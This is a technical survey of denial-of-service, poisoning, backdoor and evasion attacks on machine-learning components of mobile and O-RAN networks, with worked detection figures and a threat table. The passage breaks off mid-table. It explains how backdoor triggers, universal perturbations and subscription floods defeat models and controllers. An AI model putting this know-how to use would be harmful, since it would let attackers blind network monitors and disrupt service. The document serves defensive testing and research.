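# Denial-of-service and backdoor attacks on machine-learning components of network infrastructure

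## Where networks use machine learning and what the models depend on

Operators of communication networks now use machine-learning models for a good deal of work that engineers and fixed rules used to do, including classifying traffic, detecting intrusions, allocating radio capacity and tracing faults. A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets the parameters by fitting the function to examples, so nobody writes down the resulting rule. This report covers two kinds of attack on these models. A denial-of-service attack stops the model from answering in time. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside the model that makes it do what the attacker wants when a certain input pattern (the trigger) appears and behave normally otherwise. The openings for either attack depend on what data the models read, where they run and who supplies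 them.

### Classifiers that read flows

A traffic classifier rarely reads whole packets, because encryption hides most of their content and there are too many to read. Monitoring software instead groups packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. The software reduces each flow to a row of numbers called flow features, such as the connection's duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the average packet size, the gaps between packets, and counts of the control flags that open and close a connection. A video download produces a row with a long duration and far more bytes coming in than going out. A machine that probes for open ports produces hundreds of flows of one or two packets, most of them without a reply. The model takes a row and returns a label (web, video, attack) or a score for how unusual the flow is. An intrusion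 detection system, which monitors traffic for attacks, can then raise an alarm on certain labels or scores.

Much of the processing and memory use occurs before the model runs. To compute each row of the model's input, the software keeps an entry in memory for each open connection until the connection ends or a timer runs out, so its load grows with the number of connections as well as the volume of traffic. An attacker who controls an endpoint can also choose the size and timing of the packets it sends.

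Mobile networks have similar detectors that read signalling messages or radio measurements. *StormShield* (Giustini, Lacava and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One uses a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to classify users' packets, and disconnects a user whose share of anomalous traffic reaches 100%. Another learns only from harmless traffic and flags message sequences that do not resemble it. Giustini and colleagues object that innocent but unusual events, such as repeated connection failures, can produce the same pattern as an attack.

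### Control applications in the radio network

Unlike detectors, control applications produce output that changes how the network behaves. Most research on attacking them concerns O-RAN, a mobile radio network architecture with open interfaces between parts from different vendors.

A phone reaches the network through a base station, and the base stations together form the radio access network (the "RAN" in O-RAN). Vendors used to sell the base station as a single closed system. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which five large operators founded in 2018, divides the base station into three units (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, 2022). The radio unit sends and receives the signal, usually at the antenna. The distributed unit schedules transmissions in real time. The central unit handles the higher layers of the protocol.

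Two software controllers sit above these units. The near-real-time controller runs control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. It receives performance indicators, such as throughput and signal quality, from the central and distributed units over the E2 interface and sends control commands back. The slower controller runs loops longer than 1 second. It hosts applications called rApps, manages and trains models, and sends policies to the faster controller. rApps typically work at intervals of minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025).

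The time limit affects what kind of model an xApp can hold. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an xApp that detects a jammer, and they kept its neural networks small so that it could respond within the loop's time limit. The version that uses performance indicators has 6,546 parameters, and the one that uses spectrograms (pictures of the radio signal over time and frequency) has 163,922.

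xApps on one controller also share a database, and this matters a great deal for security. Chiejina and colleagues explain that through its programming interface, the shared data layer, xApps can read, write and modify what the database holds. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, give an example of how much can hang on that store. Their subject is traffic steering, the choice of which cell should serve which phone. One xApp collects indicators and stores them. A second reads them and predicts each phone's throughput in its own cell and the neighbouring ones, while an anomaly detector watches the same store for odd behaviour. A steering xApp combines these outputs with a policy from the slower controller, and yet another xApp sends the resulting command to the base station. A false number in the database can therefore affect a command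 several programs later. Dayaratne and colleagues also report that the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group found a lack of authentication or authorisation for the databases.

### Learning to share out fifty resource blocks

Many control xApps use reinforcement learning, in which a program trains a control policy by rewarding the actions it takes in each observed state. *How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such xApp, built to study backdoors.

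Their base station has 50 physical resource blocks, the units in which it assigns its 10 MHz channel to users. It serves three groups: broadband users with steady traffic of 4 megabits per second, machines that send about 30 kilobits per second at irregular moments, and users of low-delay services at about 10 kilobits per second. The state is a selection of performance indicators, for instance the number of connected users, the data waiting for them and their throughput, in a dataset that aggregates them every 250 milliseconds. The action is one of 21 ways to divide the blocks. Each group gets between 3 and 42, and the total cannot exceed 50. The reward measures how far each group gets what it asks for:

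r = g₁/q₁ + g₂/q₂ + g₃/q₃

Here qᵢ is the number of blocks that group i requests, and gᵢ is the number it gets. The policy is trained to maximize the sum of r over time.

Suppose the groups request 45, 6 and 5 blocks. A division into 39, 6 and 5 gets a reward of 0.87 + 1 + 1 = 2.87. Moving three blocks from the second group to the first lowers the reward to 0.93 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.43, so training would steer the policy away from that move. The formula gives every group equal weight, regardless of how much traffic it carries. An operator who dislikes this has to change the formula, because the policy learns whatever behavior the formula rewards. For the same reason, anyone who can alter the rewards during training can alter the policy.

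The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. One part, the actor, gives a probability for each of the 21 divisions, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the present state. Training makes a division more probable in similar states when it earns more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable when it earns less. Lacava and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update moves the policy. They trained the policy offline on 73 hours of measurements recorded from seven base stations on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator, which left about 35.5 million observations after cleaning. O-RAN's specifications require offline training before deployment to keep a data-driven application from causing outages on a live network.

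### Assistants for network engineers

Network operators also use language models to work through alarms, traffic data and maps of the equipment, and to propose responses to faults. The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO, for example, put such a system into commercial use across its mobile network on February 4, 2026, according to its announcement, *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026). "Agentic" means, roughly, that language models choose the next step and call other software to carry it out. Japan Industry News reports that the agents analyse data from more than one million devices, identify the suspected place of failure and recommend actions to maintenance engineers. The system reportedly cuts response time for complex failures by more than half.

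An engineer decides whether to act on this assistant's recommendations, and so has a chance to stop a bad one before it affects the network. The assistant depends on DOCOMO's own alarms and also on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the cloud service for AI agents on which it runs. DOCOMO uses the same service for work that affects the network more directly. Amazon's *NTT DOCOMO launches commercial 5G core network on AWS* describes agents that automate the deployment of the operator's 5G core, the central part of its network, and cut deployment time by about 80%.

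### One model from first data to retraining

An operator that wants to run the allocation xApp starts by collecting data. Base stations report indicators, which go into a data lake, a large store of raw records. In Habler and colleagues' scheme, a data host checks the records and assembles a dataset, and a feature store keeps the numbers that the model takes as input. All of this depends on true measurements in a consistent format. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments* (2026) reports that consistency is still a problem and that operators increasingly rely on synthetic data and digital twins (software copies of a network) for training and testing. The people who can affect the data therefore include the vendors of the reporting equipment, the staff who run the data lake, the developers of a simulator and, for a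 public dataset, its publisher.

Training requires computing time and someone to choose the features and the reward. If the operator trains in house, its own staff make those choices and the training runs on its own host. If it outsources the work, the supplier has full access to the model and can change the data, rewards and parameters. Lacava and colleagues consider outsourced training the more realistic opening for an attacker in O-RAN, because the architecture allows little training on live data.

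The finished model then goes into a catalogue with a list of the features it expects and other metadata. An operator may also buy the whole xApp from a supplier's catalogue, in which case it depends on the supplier's honesty and security. Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026), in *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations*, surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026 about rApps rather than xApps, for a study commissioned by Ericsson. Many still leave development to established vendors, but they expect a large shift towards third-party and in-house applications within two to five years. 72% expect software as a service to become the main form of licence. Under such a licence, a supplier can update the model after the operator has accepted it, so the acceptance test does not cover later versions.

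On deployment, a serving host loads and runs the model, which then needs processor time and memory on a shared platform. Chiejina and colleagues cite a warning from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group that one xApp can use so much of the shared resources that others run short. At this stage, the platform's administrators have access to the model, and developers of other xApps can at least affect its response time.

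Live input arrives over E2, usually through the shared database. The xApp needs correct and timely messages; if the indicators arrive late, it divides the blocks based on demand that has already passed. Someone who controls the reporting base station, the link or another xApp with write access can change the model's input without modifying the model.

The action follows the same path in reverse. The xApp sends its division of the blocks over E2, perhaps through a separate command xApp as in the design of Dayaratne and colleagues, and the base station applies it. This step depends on the controller's internal message router and on other xApps not sending contrary commands, so a correct decision can still fail to arrive.

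New measurements reflect the model's own decisions and return to the data lake, where they are used to retrain the model. van der Lande and colleagues describe a market moving towards continuous retraining, with outside access to training data and cloud computing. For O-RAN control models, Lacava and colleagues expect online training to be limited to fine-tuning models already trained offline. In both cases, retraining repeats earlier steps, and the same people have access to them.

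### What operators run today

Learned applications on the slower controller are in commercial service. Rakuten Symphony (2025) announced in May 2025 that its sister company Rakuten Mobile was running a controller platform across its 4G and 5G network in Japan. In February 2026, Rakuten Symphony (2026) announced a nationwide deployment of third-party rApps, which it called a "world-first". The machine-learning rApps on this network analyse performance indicators, forecast each cell's traffic and make energy-saving decisions, a process the company describes as fully automated "without human supervision". The energy saving of up to 20% is only an expectation in TelecomTV's copy of the 2025 announcement, *Rakuten Mobile and Rakuten Symphony deploy AI-powered RIC platform*. In the United States, RCR Wireless reported that AT&T has run a third-party rApp on its live network since 2025.

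These operators are ahead of most. The standards body O-RAN ALLIANCE says in *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks* (2026) that large-scale deployments are under way, but that many operators find the change slower than they expected. *Open RAN Operator Survey* (Brown, 2026), a vendor-sponsored poll, surveyed up to 90 operator employees. Only 13% described O-RAN as strategic and in active deployment in their production network, and 10% reported trials or pilots of agentic automation. Both figures count employees, so they cannot be read as shares of the world's networks.

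Several well-publicised systems are still being tested or evaluated. Vivo Brazil is testing an Ericsson service that lets engineers instruct rApps in ordinary language, according to TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*. Aira Technologies (2026) describes rApps that were written by generative AI and ran in a test environment resembling AT&T's network. Nokia (2026) reports a live run of AI inside radio signal processing with Elisa in Helsinki, laboratory measurements with Deutsche Telekom, and a BT trial planned for 2027. NTT DOCOMO announced its deployment of Nokia's automatic network optimiser in June 2026 and is still evaluating how well it works in commercial operation.

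The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists anomaly detection among the tasks to which operators already apply AI, but it gives no numbers and does not separate intrusions from equipment faults, so this is only weak evidence that operators use flow classifiers. There is even less evidence for learned xApps. The deployments at Rakuten and AT&T are of rApps, and as late as July 2026, *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) presented measured AI inference inside an xApp on a live testbed as something relatively few studies had shown. An operator may well run a learned xApp without announcing it, but the xApps of Chiejina, Lacava, Obiuwevwi and their colleagues all ran on testbeds or an emulator, not on networks serving paying subscribers.

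## Telling these attacks from evasion and ordinary poisoning

An intrusion detector may miss a malicious flow because the flow was crafted to evade it, because its training data was poisoned, because the model contains a hidden rule, or because the server was too busy to score the flow. An engineer cannot tell these causes apart by looking only at the missed flow, and they require different remedies. For example, retraining on clean data can repair a poisoned detector but does not help an overloaded server.

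Four questions separate the attacks well enough for testing: when the attacker acts, what access that takes, what happens to ordinary inputs, and what the operator sees. The first two are close to the ones that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues use to sort attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes as AI 100-2. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model.

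### One detector, attacked four ways

Take a detector that normally catches 98% of malicious flows, and send it 1,000 of them. It catches 980.

In evasion, the attacker changes an input at run time so that an untampered model gives a wrong answer. An attacker with a group of infected machines might pad their packets and vary the gaps between them until the flow features look like those of a video call. If 20 of the 1,000 flows are disguised this way and all 20 pass, the detector still catches 98% of the other 980, or about 960. The attacker needs to control only one end of the connection, although knowledge of the model helps. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who know the parameters and calculate the change directly. Others send trial inputs and watch the answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Attackers can also practise on a substitute model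 of their own.

The altered flow must still be possible. Its packet count, byte count and average packet size must be consistent, and the infected machine must still do its work. Methods borrowed from image recognition ignore such constraints and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, produce examples that no attacker could create in practice. A tester who edits rows of features directly, without generating the packets behind them, can therefore overstate the risk.

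Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the trained model by tampering with training data, rewards or model updates. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers detection of all attacks, say to 80%, so the detector catches 800 of the 1,000 flows and every other attacker on the network benefits too. The simplest method is to give training examples the wrong labels, though the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the dataset. An attacker who cannot change the labels has to use clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware files that anyone can submit to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures supply the labels.

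Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures if the test data are clean. If the operator draws the test data from the same poisoned dataset, they will contain wrong labels too, and the test will count predictions that match those labels as correct.

A backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first to plant the rule and later to present the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a certain sequence of packet sizes, and the detector catches 98% of malicious flows without the sequence but only 5% of those with it. An acceptance test that doesn't include the sequence would show a detection rate of 98%. If one malicious flow in a hundred carries the trigger in live traffic, the overall rate is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 97.1%. Few operators would investigate a drop of less than one percentage point.

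A denial-of-service attack on the model prevents it from returning answers in time. The attacker overloads the platform or sends inputs that take more computation to process. For example, a detector might still catch 98% of the malicious flows it scores but leave 40% of all flows unscored, malicious and legitimate alike. If unscored flows pass through, the detector stops 0.60 × 98% = 58.8% of malicious flows, or 588 out of 1,000. If the system drops unscored flows instead, it blocks the malicious ones among them but also cuts off legitimate users.

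The operator should see queues, timeouts and high processor load, but only if somebody measures them. A dashboard that calculates the detection rate from scored flows alone will show 98% throughout the attack.

| | Evasion | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor | Denial of service on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | While the model runs | Before or during training, including retraining | Before deployment or at retraining, then again at run time | Usually while the model runs |
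| Access needed | Influence over live input | Write access to training data, rewards or model updates | The same, or control of the parameters or training code; also a way to put the trigger into live input | Ability to send inputs or to load the shared platform |
| Ordinary inputs | Right answers | Worse answers in general | Right answers | Right answers, but late or missing |
| What the operator sees | Normal test results and isolated misses | Lower scores on trusted test data | Normal test results, with misses where the trigger appears | Delays, timeouts and unscored inputs |
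| Malicious flows caught (normally 98%) | 98%, apart from the altered flows | 80% | 98% without the trigger, 5% with it | 58.8% |

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers describe a backdoor with a pair of numbers:

attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants ÷ all triggered inputs

clean accuracy = untriggered inputs that the model answers correctly ÷ all untriggered inputs

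The attacker in the example wants malicious flows to pass, and 95% of those carrying the trigger do, so the attack success rate is 95%. This rate is of little use without the detector's performance on flows that lack the trigger, and vice versa. A broken detector that never raises an alarm has a 100% attack success rate for any pattern.

For the same reason, a tester should run each malicious flow both with and without the suspected trigger. The sound detector misses 2% of malicious flows even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for about 93 of the 95 percentage points. The poisoned detector would miss 20% of malicious flows even if the pattern added to them were meaningless.

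Clean accuracy can mislead when most traffic is harmless. For example, a detector might examine 100,000 flows without a trigger, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 980 of the malicious flows and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones, its accuracy is 98.99%. If poisoning then cuts its detection rate from 98% to 80% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, its accuracy falls only to 98.81%. A supplier who claims that an intrusion detector's clean accuracy is unaffected should therefore also report its detection and false-alarm rates.

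### Where the NIST taxonomy puts backdoors

Backdoor attacks differ from other poisoning attacks in their use of a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues, who count backdoors as a kind of poisoning, write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, meaning the inputs that the deployed model receives.

Targeted poisoning is the attack most similar to a backdoor. The attacker chooses particular inputs before training and arranges for the model to get them wrong. The attacker doesn't have to do anything at run time but can't change the chosen inputs later. With a backdoor, an attacker who knows the trigger can decide months after training which flow should pass.

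Backdoor attacks do not always require control of the training data. In the same taxonomy, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code of the training program, particularly when the operator has outsourced training, or by altering the parameters of a finished model. For an operator that buys complete xApps, these routes probably matter more than a few bad rows in a dataset, and clean training records would not rule them out. Whichever route the attacker takes, the trigger still has to reach the model's live input.

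Vassilev and colleagues classify both indiscriminate poisoning and latency attacks as availability attacks, since a model that is unreliable for everyone is no longer useful. They classify backdoors and evasion as integrity attacks. A supplier who reports testing for "availability attacks" may therefore have tested for indiscriminate poisoning (the detector that catches 80%), latency attacks (the one that leaves 40% of flows unscored), or both. They leave attacks on the platforms that host models to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a test plan based only on their list would not include flooding the platform.

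### Cases that fit two descriptions

Most of the confusing cases become clearer when we name the attacker's method and its effect separately. In sponge poisoning, for instance, the attacker tampers with training to make the model slow, so the method is poisoning and the effect is denial of service. The model's answers may all be correct, in which case an accuracy test would miss the attack. A flood detector would also miss it because there is no flood of traffic.

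In other cases, the model responds on time but users lose service. The backdoored xApp of Lacava and colleagues can starve a group of users of radio capacity when the trigger appears. Habler and colleagues give a similar example without a backdoor, in which an attacker causes a model that predicts service quality to rate one cell as the best for everybody, and the controller sends all users there. They list this under denial of service because that is the attacker's goal. The controller's response times would still look normal, so investigators would need to examine the model's decisions and inputs.

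An attacker can also turn a detector against legitimate traffic. If a detector disconnects users automatically, like the one in Giustini and colleagues' review, anyone who can make a victim's harmless packets look anomalous can have the victim cut off. This is evasion if the model is untampered, but the attacker wants a false alarm instead of a miss. Poisoning can have the same result. In an early attack on spam filters that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker sent spam full of words from ordinary mail, and the retrained filter began to reject ordinary mail. Sending real attack traffic under a victim's address can get the victim blocked without any attack on the model. Better training would not prevent this, because the detector already labels the traffic correctly.

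### Papers whose names mislead

The titles and labels in this literature are a poor guide to what the attacker did. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) studies false performance indicators sent to the near-real-time controller. The attacker either intercepts reports on the E2 interface or controls a base-station unit that sends them. The attacker does not alter the target model's training data, and the paper places the tampering in "the inference phase", when a trained model is at work. By the definitions above, this is evasion if the program that reads the reports is a trained model, and false input otherwise.

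The researchers argue that the attack would cause harm but do not measure it. They consider six uses of the controller and rate the likely damage as high for traffic steering, where false values could trigger bad handovers, and for energy saving, where the controller might switch off cells that people are using. Their experiment tested a detector of false reports. They ran a commercial emulator for three hours with 50 devices and three base stations, and recorded six indicators per device every second. For some devices, they then replaced the true values with random ones drawn from a distribution whose mean and covariance they had enlarged by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

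A neural network that reads sequences of reports found between 62% and 99% of the false values, doing better with longer sequences and larger distortions. The distortions were random and all of one kind, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would detect values an attacker chose carefully. The check takes 40 to 50 milliseconds, which Alimohammadi and colleagues consider acceptable for the near-real-time controller, but that is too slow for the controller's fastest loops, which take 10 milliseconds.

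In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which a cell falsifies the indicators it reports about itself. They call this evasion, but in their overview of earlier work they label the KPI Poisoning study "Poison", even though both attacks send false live reports to the same controller.

The attacker studied by Aizikovich and colleagues has a financial motive. Where several operators share a network, an operator may receive payment for each subscriber its cells serve. The malicious cell trains a substitute for the model that predicts service quality, uses it to find small changes that would raise its own predicted quality, and reports the altered numbers. In a simulation with six cells and 50 phones, the cell's average number of users rose by 148.5%, from 4.27 to 10.61. The researchers give the increase as 248.5%, which is actually the ratio of the two numbers.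 When two cells reported altered numbers at once, a neighbouring cell's average fell by about half, from 14.34 users to 7.23.

They also built a detector, which compares each cell's reports with that cell's past behaviour and with the rest of the network. It caught all the false reports in their test, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. They ran all their experiments in one small simulated layout, against an attacker who knew which traffic-steering method the controller used.

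Each time the steering xApp requests a prediction, the quality predictor fits a new, small forecasting model to recent reports and applies it immediately. This blurs the line between evasion and poisoning, because the false reports are both training data and live input. Evasion still seems the more useful label because the remedy is the same as for evasion. Once the false reports drop out of the recent history, the next fit is sound.

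The third case is *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an evasion attack, as its title says, but its description of the threat calls the attack "data poisoning via inference data access". A malicious application watches another application's inputs and decisions, trains a copy of that application's model, and then writes altered measurements to the shared database. One of the targets is the interference-detecting xApp of Chiejina and colleagues.

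Calculating a separate perturbation for every input can take too long for an xApp's control loop, so Gajjar and colleagues also compute universal perturbations, each a single pattern that causes errors when the attacker adds it to many different inputs. With DenseNet, an existing neural-network design, as the copy, the target's accuracy was still 99.4% at the tightest limit on the perturbation's size, but fell to 37.3% at ten times that limit.

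A universal perturbation resembles a trigger because one fixed pattern repeatedly fools the model, but nobody trained the model to respond to it. A tester who finds such a pattern can try it on a second model, trained separately on trusted data for the same task. Vassilev and colleagues report that universal perturbations tend to carry over between different networks, so a pattern that fools both models points to evasion. A pattern that fools only the supplier's model is grounds for suspecting a backdoor, but not proof, because some perturbations do not carry over.

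Classifying attacks by where the attacker writes data, as in these three cases, works until the operator retrains on stored live reports. A false indicator that misled a model in March can then poison the model retrained in April. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk for detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors while those readings are being collected can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. After an incident, the operator should therefore remove the false inputs from the stored data as well as the live stream.

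### Who can mount which attack

Habler and colleagues match the people and companies around an O-RAN network to the access each has. The table combines their analysis with the threat models in the three attack studies. "Insider" covers the operator's staff and those who run its infrastructure.

| Actor | What the actor controls | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber device | Its own traffic and measurements | Evasion and denial of service; poisoning or a backdoor only if the operator trains on its data |
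| Rogue cell | The indicators it reports | The same, with more influence over what the controller sees |
| xApp vendor | Its own model and code, and whatever it may write to the shared database | A backdoor in its own model; evasion against other xApps; denial of service through shared resources |
| Data or model supplier | The training data, and sometimes the training and the model | Poisoning, a backdoor, or a model that runs slowly |
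| Insider | Depends on the job, up to the whole platform | All of them |

The subscriber device has the least access and is the easiest to obtain. According to Habler and colleagues, it can change its own behaviour and observe the decisions that affect it, which is enough for evasion with a substitute model. Some attacks do not require a subscription. In work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that Aizikovich and colleagues review, jamming reduced the coverage achieved by a learned connection controller by up to 25%, and calculated changes to phones' measurements reduced it by up to 50%. Aizikovich and colleagues also list a defence against phones that flood xApps. Planting a backdoor from a phone is much harder because the phone would have to contribute enough training data, normally without any control over the labels.

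A rogue cell reports on its own load and on all the phones it serves, so its false numbers cover more of the network than a phone's. Aizikovich and colleagues point out that the cell's operator may be honest, because someone who compromises the cell's supply chain could falsify its reports even in a network with a single owner. Alimohammadi and colleagues summarise earlier analyses, some of which also name malicious base-station units as possible sources of denial of service over E2.

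Published analyses differ on how far the damage from a malicious xApp vendor can spread. Habler and colleagues assume that a vendor can compromise only the application it wrote. Gajjar and colleagues assume that the damage can spread through the shared database, because an xApp can alter the measurements that other xApps read if the operator grants overly broad write permissions. The second assumption is the safer basis for a test.

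O-RAN's admission checks do not establish how a model will behave on an input that nobody has tried. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the controller verifies an operator-signed certificate and the integrity of the software package, which establishes who supplied the package and that nobody changed it on the way. They add that most controllers do not monitor an application's behaviour after admission.

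Habler and colleagues contradict themselves about what data suppliers can do. Their text says that a third party providing data or a model has full knowledge and control of the training set, the training process and the model, and can also direct the phones it owns. Their summary table gives the same party no more access than an ordinary phone. The difference may come from grouping together businesses as different as a labelling service and a seller of finished models. An operator would do better to ask what each supplier can change than to rely on either description. A supplier with the access described in the text could carry out both parts of a backdoor attack, planting the rule in training and sending the trigger from its own phones.

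Insiders range from a technician who can edit one dataset to the administrators of the computing platform. Habler and colleagues assume that the providers of container software and hardware can reach everything that runs on their products, including the training data and the model. They do not assume that these providers are malicious. Attackers can also get in through an honest provider, as in the SolarWinds compromise, where they spread malicious code through a trusted company's software updates.

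### What has happened outside the laboratory

Vassilev and colleagues list several real cases of poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malware, so that it would misclassify that family. All of these systems kept learning from new input after their release, so outsiders could add to their training data.

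Real evasion attacks are often simpler than those in research. Analysts examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with techniques such as cropping or blurring images. In the case closest to network operation, researchers at Palo Alto Networks evaded a deep-learning detector of malware command-and-control traffic. Vassilev and colleagues say this demonstration did not lead to attacks in the wild.

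None of these cases involves a backdoor or a denial-of-service attack on a model, and none concerns a model that a network operator runs. The O-RAN literature does not supply such cases either. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of threats, attacks and defences, but the only research works it includes are those with a proof of concept or an experiment. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's specifications list dozens of threats to the distributed unit and the cloud platform, among others, that the collected papers hardly test.

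Gajjar and colleagues cite two ordinary breaches to show that intruders can get into an operator's systems. One at NTT Com exposed information on nearly 18,000 organisations, and one at SK Telecom leaked 26.96 million user records. They do not claim that anyone tampered with a model in either case.

None of these works documents either attack against an operating network. This is only weak evidence that neither has occurred, because none of the works was designed to collect incidents from operators, and an operator that never noticed a trigger would have nothing to report.

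## Testing whether the platform that runs the models can be overloaded

The allocation xApp described earlier depends on the controller that runs it and on the links that carry its indicators and commands. An attacker who overloads any of these can stop the xApp from working without attacking the model itself.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group, Working Group 11, maintains a list of threats to the architecture. Yu and Kim (2026) report in *Performance Analysis of an AI-Based IDS xApp for Cyberattack Anomaly Detection* that about 60% of the threats in the 2026 edition involve denial of service or degraded performance. That figure is a share of the listed threats and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. Abed Zadeh, Siniarski and colleagues report in *RadioShield* that the same edition ranks signalling overload and abuse of control messages among the high-priority risks.

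### One application that asks too often

An xApp gets measurements by sending a subscription request to the controller. The controller's subscription manager passes the request to the base station, which then sends reports at the agreed interval. The manager can set up or cancel only one subscription at a time with a given base station, so other requests for that station have to wait.

*Endless Subscriptions* (Klement, Brighente and colleagues, 2025), a study by TU Delft and the universities of Passau and Padua, tested what happens when one xApp sends subscription requests continuously. The researchers modified sample xApps to do this on two open-source controllers, FlexRIC and the one from the O-RAN Software Community (OSC). Every request was valid, and neither controller limited how many an application could send. The attacker could be the xApp's vendor, another operator sharing the equipment,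 or an intruder who has taken over an installed xApp.

| Controller | Base station | Effect of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| FlexRIC | Emulated | Controller crashed shortly before the 40-second mark of a 120-second run |
| FlexRIC | srsRAN, a software base station | Controller crashed in the same way |
| OSC, H release | Simulated | Base station crashed after about 22 seconds; part of the controller crashed about 4 seconds after the station restarted |
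| OSC, I release | Simulated | New base stations often failed to connect, and failed more often at higher request rates |

The causes differed. In FlexRIC, the flood made connections to the base stations time out, and a check in the code was written to stop the program when that happened. The developers' first fix dealt with the check but not the flood, and the controller still crashed. Klement and colleagues suspect that the older OSC release used an inefficient algorithm and that the newer one simply ran out of resources.

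Even in the spike after a restart, FlexRIC used the equivalent of only 1.33 of the machine's six processor cores, or 22% of the total, and memory use was unremarkable. An alarm on processor or memory use would probably not have gone off.

Restarting FlexRIC alone did not help, because it immediately tried to process the messages left over from the flood. Normal operation returned only after restarting everything, including the base station's central and distributed units. Klement and colleagues expect phones that are already connected to stay connected during the attack, but the full restart would disconnect them.

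In *VOTA*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) aimed a similar flood at the base station's end of the E2 interface. Their paper is mainly about how researchers can share a testbed, and the attack is one of its two demonstrations. They ran two base stations with real radios on one 32-core computer and gave each its own cores and frequency band. A malicious xApp sent one station more subscription requests than it could process within a few seconds. That station crashed and its throughput collapsed in both directions, while the other was unaffected. As in the Delft study, nothing limited the requests.

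The attacked station shared eight processor cores with the controller and the core network, so the flood may have harmed it partly by taking processor time. Liu and colleagues also give no request rate, so operators cannot compare the flood with the load on their own systems.

### Phones that never finish connecting

Flooding a controller this way requires an xApp, whereas a signalling storm requires only a radio device. When a phone asks to connect, the base station reserves a record for it and waits for the phone to complete the procedure. The attacker's device sends repeated connection requests, each under a new temporary identity, and never completes the procedure. It doesn't need a subscription, because authentication comes later in the procedure.

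Giustini and colleagues reproduced this over the air against a software base station that could hold 16 records by default. One device sending 45.7 requests a second filled them in 326 milliseconds on average, close to the 350 milliseconds predicted by dividing 16 by 45.7. A larger limit only delays exhaustion. When they raised the limit in steps to 64, the time to exhaustion grew in proportion, and by the same division 64 records would last about 1.4 seconds.

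Storms also change the measurements fed to control models. Abed Zadeh and colleagues connected three 5G modems to a physical testbed and produced two kinds of storm, each for 30 minutes. In the reboot storm, the modems disconnected and reconnected in cycles of roughly 5, 7 and 10 seconds. In the handover storm, the researchers switched one distributed unit off and on every minute or two, forcing its devices to move to another unit.

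During the storms, the devices transferred less data, and the share of data blocks received with errors rose in both directions. Signal quality also fluctuated less. The rolling standard deviation of the signal-to-interference ratio averaged about 6 decibels in normal traffic, 3.27 in the handover storm and 0.31 in the reboot storm, when devices never stayed connected for long. A monitoring rule that is triggered by an unusually erratic signal would miss both storms.

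During a storm, low throughput could look much like low demand to the allocation xApp, and its policy might then give too little capacity to users who are trying to send. This is an inference, since neither group ran a control model on the altered measurements.

### Why delay rises so sharply near capacity

Suppose a controller can serve 200 requests a second, or one every 5 milliseconds on average. In the simplest queueing model, the mean delay, including both waiting and service, is

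mean delay = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

At 150 requests a second, the delay is 20 milliseconds. At 199, it is one second, the upper limit of the near-real-time control loop. An attacker who adds 49 requests a second to a normal load of 150 therefore raises the load by about a third and the delay fiftyfold.

The controller needs idle time to catch up because requests arrive unevenly, even when their average rate is steady. At 150 requests a second, it is idle a quarter of the time and soon clears a burst. At 199, it is idle 0.5% of the time, so it usually hasn't cleared one burst when the next arrives.

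A mean can hide many missed deadlines. In this model, the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t). For a deadline of 100 milliseconds:

| Arrivals per second | Mean delay | Requests that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 ms | Under 0.01% |
| 150 | 20 ms | 0.7% |
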